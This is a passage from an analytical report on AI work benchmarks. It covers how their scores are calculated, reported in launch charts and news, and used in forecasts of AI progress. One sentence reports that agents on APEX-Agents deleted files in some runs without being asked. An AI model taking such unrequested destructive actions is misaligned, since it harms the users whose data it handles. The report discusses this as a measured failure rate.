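In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from a particular set of annual accounts. In about 88% of the tasks the agent has to reply with a written message, as it does here, and in the rest it has to create or edit a file. Experts who had not seen the tasks before attempted 96 of them and took an average of 1.4 hours per task. They found minor faults in about 10%, which Mercor then corrected throughout the benchmark.

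Each task has a rubric with one to ten criteria, four on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. An AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, grades the work one criterion at a time. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.5% of 747 test items. The criteria are mostly checkable facts, which probably explains why this grader did so much better than the AI judge of the Remote Labor Index. Gemini 3 Flash also graded its own answers, and it came first on the original leaderboard. Vidgen and colleagues checked 84 of its verdicts on those answers and found one undeserved pass, a similar rate to that for other models. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of favouritism.

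The low scores partly reflect how Mercor chose the tasks. Experts could test their draft tasks on leading models and revise them to make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this had moved the tasks away from ordinary work. Because the tasks were selected for difficulty, a score of 24% does not measure the share of an analyst's weekly work that AI can do.

Gemini 3 Flash's score of 24.0% in January 2026 was an average over eight attempts at each task. The model solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% in all eight attempts. Agents also deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs (about one in 850), although they were never asked to. That rate is low, but a bank would hardly tolerate it in its live folders.

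Before writing the tasks, Mercor asked 227 professionals how they spend their working time. They spent 47% of it on the core activities from which Mercor drew the tasks, such as financial modelling and legal research, and the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that passed every task would therefore leave more than half of their working time unaffected.

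### How the scores have changed

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fastest. In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%. Import AI (2026) and other newsletters reported 16.1% because, according to The Decoder, judges had at first assessed only 218 projects. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3%, which corresponds to 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The top score rose tenfold in the nine months after Brand and Burnham's review, in which they considered it reasonable to expect this benchmark to saturate last of the three.

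The test setup changed as well as the models. At launch, each project had a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Each agent had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip when it needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. A client might well buy AI work in this form, so this is a fair way to test what AI can do.

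*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, September 2026) reported a best score of 30.0% on APEX-Agents, achieved by Claude Opus 4.8. This equalled the leaderboard's top score in February, but it does not show that progress had stopped, because Mak and colleagues used their own version of the test environment and the model's default reasoning setting, whereas Mercor had used high settings where it could.

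| Date | GDPval (wins or ties) | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, Manus | |
| January 2026 | | | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash |
| February 2026 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | |
| September 2026 | | | 30.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 (Mak and colleagues' setup) |
| November 2026 | | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 | |

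The version of GDPval now in use, GDPval-AA v2, comes from Artificial Analysis rather than OpenAI and scores models on a different scale. Models attempt the 220 public tasks, and AI judges compare the results in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, version 2, from June 2026, replaced the single AI judge with a rotating panel of three and raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250. It also placed the professionals' own work on the scale, at about 1000.

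The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 1861 on this version, more than 100 points above Fable 5. Taken literally, its 861-point lead over the professionals means that judges would prefer the model's work about 140 times out of 141. That is hard to believe, because human judges still preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.2 Pro's in 26% of comparisons in February, and the Remote Labor Index's AI judge overrated newer models by a factor of two to three. The ratings are more useful for ranking models than for comparing them with people. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version 2.1, which fixes an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so ratings from that version should not be mixed with earlier ones.

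### Why the February scores were so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, 23% on APEX-Agents and between 2% and 3% on the Remote Labor Index, though with somewhat different reasoning settings. The gap between the three top scores of February 2026 must therefore come from the tests, even though two different models produced those scores.

The kind of output probably matters most for the Remote Labor Index. Models can write a report or build a spreadsheet with code, and check much of it as text. To check an animation or a building design, they have to judge it by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check and correct such work. Brand and Burnham also point to AI models' general weakness with images and sound.

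Scores on APEX-Agents were much lower than on GDPval. The passing standard is a better explanation than output format, which can't account for the gap because most APEX-Agents tasks need only a short written answer. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model tested on both, contrasts GDPval's emphasis on the quality of a finished product with APEX-Agents' strict criteria for completion. GDPval graders may still prefer a market report with one wrong figure to the professional's version, but the same error can fail the whole task on APEX-Agents.

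Under the all-or-nothing rule, Gemini 3 Flash passed only 24.0% of the tasks in Mercor's data, though it met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task. Partial credit would have added about 15 points, only a third of the 44-point gap between the two benchmarks in February. The search through irrelevant files and the selection of hard tasks probably account for much of the rest, though nobody has measured their effects separately. APEX-Agents also has no published human score, so it is unclear what score would match that of professionals.

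Task length explains less of models' success than one might expect from METR's chart. The average task takes people about two hours on APEX-Agents and seven on GDPval, yet models did far better on GDPval. Within GDPval, win rates fall as tasks get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from its July results on the Remote Labor Index, it found that models succeeded as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. For example, a skilled musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music, which models can't do, but models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

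Weak scaffolds lowered some scores, but by much less than the gaps between the benchmarks. Brand and Burnham suspected that APEX-Agents' scaffold held models back, because many of its 79 tools only repackage standard Python programs that models already know how to use. Mak and colleagues tested a similar idea on all 480 tasks by replacing the special tools with a plain command line. Opus 4.8 rose from 24.2% to 30.0% and GPT-5.5 from 23.3% to 28.3%, and both used a little over half as much text. Brand and Burnham were therefore right, but a gain of five or six points would have closed little of the gap to 74%.

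On the Remote Labor Index, the scaffold also determined which other AI tools a model could use. In the command-line setup, agents made videos with Google's Veo 3, so GPT-5 could fail a project because Veo had garbled the lettering. GPT-5 still scored higher in that setup (1.7%, or four projects) than when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard (0.8%, or two projects). Since scores stayed low even after the organisers improved the setup, most of the February gap was probably real.

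Brand and Burnham's main criticism of all three benchmarks is that the AI gets one request and delivers once. It can't ask the client what they meant, show a draft or learn from a complaint, and it needs no knowledge of a company's policies or strategy. Because this criticism applies to all three, it doesn't help explain the differences between them. Brand and Burnham also consider the names too broad, since the Remote Labor Index covers only a small part of remote labour and GDPval only a small part of GDP. They compare the three to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers a narrow part of a profession.

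### What AI work costs once someone has checked it

Patwardhan and colleagues used GDPval to estimate how much AI could save. An average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361 at typical US wages. GPT-5 did it for less than a dollar, about 474 times cheaper. The saving is that large only if every result is usable. GPT-5's result was good enough in only 39% of cases, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a piece of AI work, at a cost of $86.

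Their more realistic scenario has an expert ask the AI once, check the result, and do the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the cost of the AI's attempt, R the cost of the review, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the cost of doing it by hand. For GPT-5 this gives about 1 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or $307. The work becomes 1.18 times cheaper instead of 474 times. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded in 12.5% of cases, using AI would have cost more than not using it.

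Using AI saves money when this sum is less than H, which happens when w is greater than (M + R)/H. Suppose a task costs $400 by hand and $10 by AI. If checking the AI's work costs $50, using AI saves money when its success rate is above 60/400, or 15%. If checking costs $300, the success rate must be above 310/400, or 77.5%. The table gives the expected cost per task, for comparison with the $400 cost by hand.

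| Success rate | Check costs $50 | Check costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $400 | $650 |
| 41% | $296 | $546 |
| 74% | $164 | $414 |
| 90% | $100 | $350 |

Whether a system saves money depends on the cost of checking its work as well as how often it succeeds. A system that succeeds 41% of the time saves over $100 per task when checks are cheap, while one that succeeds 74% of the time loses money when they are expensive. A client can check a sound effect by listening to it for a few seconds, but an analyst may have to rebuild much of a company valuation to check it. Benchmark scores don't include this cost, and the time judges spent may understate it, because they had a professional's finished version to compare against, which a real client wouldn't have.

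Asking the model to try again after a failure could save more. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GPT-5's work would be 1.63 times cheaper if the expert kept asking until a result was good enough. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures, but results from APEX-Agents suggest otherwise. If Gemini 3 Flash had a 24% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 89% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but it solved only 36.7%. Most of its failures were on tasks that it never solved. In practice, an expert would also improve the request after each failure, which could raise the chance of success, so repeated attempts may save less than the calculation predicts but more than the APEX-Agents results imply.

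The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes the expert redoes every rejected task from scratch. GPT-5's rejected work was often acceptable, and correcting it would usually be cheaper. The formula also includes the cost of reviewing AI work but not human work, which a supervisor would often check too.

The estimate is too optimistic about errors that the reviewer misses. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, which is roughly 2% of all its tasks. If the reviewer missed all of these, an average loss of $3,000 each would cancel the saving of $54 per task.

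## How do benchmark scores reach the public and investors?

Most people who judge AI by its benchmark scores find the scores in developers' launch announcements, indexes that combine many tests, news stories, or investor newsletters, and never see the tasks. The people who produce these sources choose which scores to show, and they can easily leave out details such as the effort setting.

### Launch charts

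OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, "at just 5% of the cost". The headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeated the claim without naming the benchmark. Someone who read only the headline would conclude that Astra works better than Fable at a twentieth of the price.

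*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and only 150 of the tasks are public. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, usually by a program. On many tasks, the work earns nothing unless it meets a certain condition. In a machining task, for example, the accuracy of the surface counts only if the cutting tool doesn't collide with anything.

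Sun and colleagues report both the pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full marks, and the average score, which includes partial credit. On the easiest of three tiers, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed 38.1% of the tasks and averaged 64.7%. On the hardest tier, it passed none but averaged 11.2%. The two measures can also rank systems differently. Running the same model, the team's own scaffold averaged higher than Codex on all three tiers, but Codex passed slightly more tasks overall (24.0% against 23.0%). OpenAI's 5.5-point lead is in the average score with partial credit, so Astra may not have passed more tasks than Fable.

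OpenAI compared Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting with Fable at its maximum, IBTimes UK reported. More effort usually raises a score, so the settings probably didn't favour Astra on quality, but they did on cost, because a model at its maximum setting typically writes much more text before it finishes. Both companies charge $8 per million tokens (units of text) that a model reads and $40 per million that it writes, so most of the twentyfold difference in cost must come from the amount of text, apart from discounts on repeated input.

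The cost difference was much smaller on other tests. OpenAI itself reported that Astra cost about a sixth as much as Fable on a legal benchmark. When Artificial Analysis ran the previous versions of both models at their maximum settings in September, Astra cost 43% as much as Fable. Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's charts "somewhat selected" and saw no good reason to run Fable at its maximum setting. But he noted that OpenAI's models reached any given score at a far lower price on most of the charts.

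Astra's average covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. The exclusion probably doesn't explain Astra's 5.5-point lead. To close that gap, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the other 113 (5.5 × 122/9). A more believable difference of 30 points would change the gap by about 2 points. However, a customer who pays for Fable also gets the fallback model's work, so the 113-task average describes the model better than the product.

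The choice of scaffold could matter more. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in two scaffolds, Cursor and Claude Code, and it averaged 7 points higher in Cursor on the easiest tier and 8.5 points higher on the middle one. Chance also affects the scores. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is a guess but plausible when many scores are zero, the average over 122 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The difference between two models on the same tasks typically has a similar margin. The comparison is decent evidence that Astra can match Fable on this benchmark for much less money, but weak evidence that Astra is better, and it doesn't show that the saving is 95% on other work.

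The results of GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, show how much a score can depend on the scaffold. In its launch announcement in September, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to navigate unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score of 99.9% in a scaffold that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard scaffold, where the model could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. Both results are genuine, but readers who see only the first will get a very different impression of the model from those who see both.

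Developers also choose which benchmarks to show. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) warned that OpenAI and Anthropic run few tests under identical conditions, so it compared the two models only on nine benchmarks that had similar conditions or came from independent testers. Astra led on five, including scientific work and web development, and Fable on four, including office projects. Either company could have published an accurate chart showing only the benchmarks its own model won.

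### How an index combines tests

An index avoids part of this problem, because an outside organisation chooses the tests and runs every model itself. Developers and corporate buyers closely watch the rankings of Artificial Analysis, according to VentureBeat. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a model's score on one test and each w is that test's weight. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, nine tests fall into four categories of equal weight: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The coding benchmark FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so 10 more points on it add 1.5 points to the index.

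Some test results have to be converted to percentages before they are added to the index. AA-Briefcase, which also counts for 15%, gives models tasks from invented office projects with thousands of files and produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. In September, Fable 5.1's rating of 1662 became 58.1% and GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1562 became 53.1%. At a 15% weight, Fable's lead was worth 0.75 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by a smaller number, the same lead would have counted for more.

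### Three sets of scores in one week

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, while Artificial Analysis was revising its index. The scores in the table come from the Turkish news site TRT Haber. Version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had called a minor update, was already a month old, so only the other two versions were new that week.

| Version | Main changes | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Weight of private tests |
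|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (6 August) | New AI graders | 66 | 61 | 20% |
| 4.2 (4 September) | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond | 57 | 55 | 40% |
| 4.3 (a few days later) | Harder Terminal-Bench, new test of office automation | 53 | 53 | 45% |

The scores fell because the tests became harder, not because the models became worse. GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had saturated, was replaced by harder ones such as GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents and had a top score of 33.2%. Terminal-Bench was also updated. Fable 5 had scored 84.3% on version 2.1, and its successor Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on version 4.0. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so a fall of that size lowers the index by about 3 points, which is most of Fable's drop from 57 to 53.

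Astra's score fell by 8 points, compared with 13 for Fable 5.1 and 12 for Claude Opus 5. Astra led Fable by 7 points on both GDP.pdf and the new Terminal-Bench, and each lead was worth 0.7 points on the index, but Fable's lead on AA-Briefcase offset one of them. Most of the 5-point change in the gap between Astra and Fable must therefore have come from older tests that Artificial Analysis removed or gave less weight, where Fable had apparently been ahead.

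Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more private tests, which developers can't game so easily. It had planned these changes for version 5 and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided models were improving too fast to wait. These are good reasons, because a saturated test adds nearly the same number of points to every leading model's score, and a company can't train on tasks it has never seen.

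Outsiders can't check private tests for the kinds of faults they found in SWE-bench Pro. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four projects, so each project determines almost 4% of the index on average. Artificial Analysis has published a smaller sample of the benchmark.

The revisions quickly made news reports out of date. R&D World reported at Astra's launch that the model was in third place, five points behind Fable 5.1. Within days the two were tied for first. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported in July that six companies had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. On the version 4.3 scale, only Anthropic and OpenAI had one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 59 points in July to 47 in September.

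Comparisons over a longer period are even less reliable. Version 4.0 of the index, from January 2026, had ten tests, and by November all ten had been changed or removed. GDPval was added in January and removed in October. A rise or fall in scores between two dates therefore means little unless both scores come from the same version.

Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, but according to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 did better on office projects and scientific programming, while Astra did better on command-line work and office automation. A law firm and a software company could therefore reasonably choose different models. A high score on the index is good evidence that a model belongs to the leading group, but a lead of a few points depends heavily on which tests the index includes.

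### From a pass rate to a claim about jobs

News stories often describe benchmark tasks as job tasks. PYMNTS reported the best system's 24.0% pass rate on Agents' Last Exam under the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) likewise reported scores below 25% on "job tasks".

The pass rate is correct, but it doesn't come from typical job tasks. Professionals submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and about a quarter of the tasks tested are in an especially hard tier. With partial credit, the same system averaged roughly 42% across the three tiers. A headline saying AI earns 42% of the marks on difficult professional projects would have been just as accurate and much less discouraging.

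PYMNTS reports that Yiyou Sun told an interviewer the team built the exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. A low pass rate is good evidence that this had not happened by mid-2026, because a system that fails most of these projects can hardly be better than professionals at almost everything. Jobs include much that the exam leaves out, so a high pass rate would be weaker evidence that AI had surpassed humans. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic and write that high scores would show that AI is good enough for real industrial adoption.

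High scores can instead lead people to overstate what AI can do. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which would mean "AI can do 41% of remote work" only if the benchmark's freelance projects represented all remote work. The benchmark leaves out teamwork and talking to clients.

The claim that "AI can replace 41% of remote workers" goes a step further by assuming that a job consists entirely of such projects. In Mercor's survey of professionals, the core activities behind the APEX-Agents tasks took up 47% of working time. If AI could do 41.3% of that core work, it would cover about 19% of working time (0.413 × 0.47), before accounting for the need to check the results. This calculation is only an illustration because it mixes different kinds of work, but it shows how much the percentage can shrink when it refers to working hours instead of projects.

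Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### METR's chart in the news and on Wall Street

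An April 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express, describes METR's time-horizon chart as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers. METR had about 30 employees at the time. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, said in the article that METR's evaluations had been "hugely influential" and reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley.

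People use the chart to support different conclusions. Technology optimists cite it as evidence that AGI is close, while people who worry about AI safety cite it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. Investors look for signs that the boom is slowing down or speeding up. The reporter suspects that some readers see in it what they already believed. Sceptics used another METR study, in which AI tools had slowed programmers down, in a similar way.

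The article notes that the chart doesn't measure how likely an AI takeover is or how many jobs AI can displace, and METR gives the same warning about jobs. But this careful article also repeats two common misreadings. It introduces METR's work with the question of how long an agent can work before getting stuck, and it says the chart shows the length of task that agents complete "reliably", although the threshold is a 50% success rate. Readers who see only the curve will probably make similar mistakes, since even a reporter who spent an afternoon with METR's researchers made them.

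The article's claims about money are harder to assess. It says that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the chart's upward trend, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. But companies also buy chips to serve their customers and keep up with competitors, and they would want better models even without METR's chart. The chart may have strengthened investors' confidence, but the size of the spending doesn't show by how much.

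A Hindustan Times story about the launch of Fable 5.2 makes a similar inference, describing the model's benchmark results as "just the momentum Anthropic would have hoped for" before the company's shares went on sale to the public. The story lists scores in coding, office automation and robotics but quotes no investor. It is evidence that a journalist thought the scores would matter to the market, but not that they did.

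### Do scores change what people believe?

In all of these cases, the evidence that benchmarks influence people is what they write and cite. The software blogger Willison (2026), for instance, wrote that a new DeepSeek model "may currently be the best value-per-intelligence model out there", based on its price and its position in Artificial Analysis' ranking. The ranking probably shaped his opinion, since he gives it as a reason. Other writers may have formed an opinion first and then looked for a chart to support it, as the New York Times reporter suspected some of METR's readers had done.

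Evidence would be more direct if it came from comparing people's beliefs with and without the score. Researchers could ask people to estimate what a model can do before and after they see its results, or show two groups the same data on differently scaled axes. METR's chart would suit the second test, because its straight line would look like a sudden rise on a linear scale. For investors, researchers could compare share prices just before and after a result comes out. They would need results that weren't released with a new product or price cut, which are hard to find among launch charts.

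The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that scores have less influence on people who can try a model themselves. Astra led several benchmarks at its launch, but most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative. The media company Every tested it on its own work, and none of its staff who tried the model switched back to it. Some mathematicians and programmers with very hard problems were enthusiastic. These opinions came from users who volunteered them, not from a survey. Investors and newspaper readers usually can't run such tests and have to rely more on the published scores.

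## How do benchmark trends enter forecasts and safety decisions?

Forecasters extend a benchmark trend to a level that matters, such as the point at which AI could replace programmers, to estimate when AI will reach it. AI companies and governments use the same trends to judge when models need stricter safeguards.

### From a trend to a date

METR's time horizon lends itself to such forecasts because it has no maximum score and has grown roughly exponentially. The calculation needs a current level, a target and a doubling time:

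months to target = doubling time × log₂(target/current level).

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.4 doublings. The table uses METR's latest and original doubling times.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
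|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

A model would therefore reach a time horizon of one working month in spring 2027 at the faster rate or spring 2028 at the slower one. An error in the starting level matters less than the choice of doubling time. If all horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler considered possible, the date would move by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

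The arithmetic holds only if the trend continues. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, doubted that it would, because companies had recently been putting a fast-growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and a share can't grow for long. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old rate. METR's November update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, which shows no slowdown so far.

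The forecast also assumes that METR's tasks are representative of the work in question. As with shorter horizons, a 167-hour horizon would not by itself mean that AI could replace a programmer.

### AI 2027 and its record

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company's AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the group. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, ranked first in a forecasting initiative at the research institute RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

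The scenario's coding timeline used METR's horizons but had them grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the scenario's chart had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months and, by the end of 2027, tasks that take them more than a year.

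AI 2027 also predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best published results that summer were between 74% and 77%, and Anthropic was reporting more than 85% by April 2026. The missed prediction is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the benchmark's faulty tests limited how high an agent could legitimately score.

Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experienced forecasters and AI experts predicted results on several AI benchmarks, most of them academic. The median forecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasts of benchmark scores have therefore been both too high and too low, and estimating what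 a score means for jobs or research can add further error.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Around the start of 2026, it moved its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the authors had expected later dates than 2027 even when they published it.

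A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The reasons for the change included METR's revised task suite, results for newly tested models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. These all concern a single chart, so METR's choice of tasks directly affected the forecast.

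By August the group relied less on time horizons because it was unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. It gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and expected the gain (uplift minus 1) to double every five months. The gain would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which again leads to spring 2028. This method needs few benchmark scores, but it depends partly on what employees say about their own productivity, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

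### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters also want to compare models that METR has not tested or can't measure with its existing tasks. Many use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

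score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical procedure estimates these values from the available results. It doesn't need every model to have taken every test, as long as the tests overlap enough. When Epoch AI described the method, it covered around 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

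Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 95% and 50%. The same improvement adds 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark, which is nearly saturated, and 23 on the hard one.

Epoch AI's scores are meaningful only relative to one another, on a scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

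Epoch AI noted that when the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons that nobody has measured. If one model has a four-hour horizon, a model that scores 20 points higher would have an estimated horizon four doublings longer, or 64 hours. But the estimate is sensitive to the number of points per doubling. It would be about 40 hours if a doubling took six points and 128 hours if it took four.

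Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. Naam objects that such figures describe success on a benchmark, and that the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google would take people only minutes. Converting index scores to hours also adds no independent evidence about long tasks, because it assumes that the old relationship between index and horizon continues where METR has no measurements. Epoch AI itself says it is over-simplified to assume that one number can capture a model's capability.

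### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes scores for models the company hasn't released. METR staff studied it during eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

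The AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At five points per doubling, the faster pace would shorten the doubling time of Anthropic models' time horizons from four months to about two. These doubling times are converted from AECI points, whereas METR's trend of 3.6 months is measured and covers models from several companies.

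Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the ratio of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier models having scores that were too low, or to Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

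A low starting rate inflates the acceleration ratio. If Anthropic's true earlier pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, an increase to 29 is an acceleration by a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.9. METR itself warned that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, and Naam attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they can't check the data that most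 clearly contradict that argument.

Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It based this judgement on internal data on algorithms, computing power and staff numbers, and on about 15 interviews.

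The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw informal polls in which employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up one employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. They did not establish how much AI contributed.

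Readers can't settle this disagreement with the published report because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. The redactions also make the case seem to depend more on benchmarks than it did for METR, because the index is the main evidence that outsiders can still see.

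### How the estimate changed forecasts

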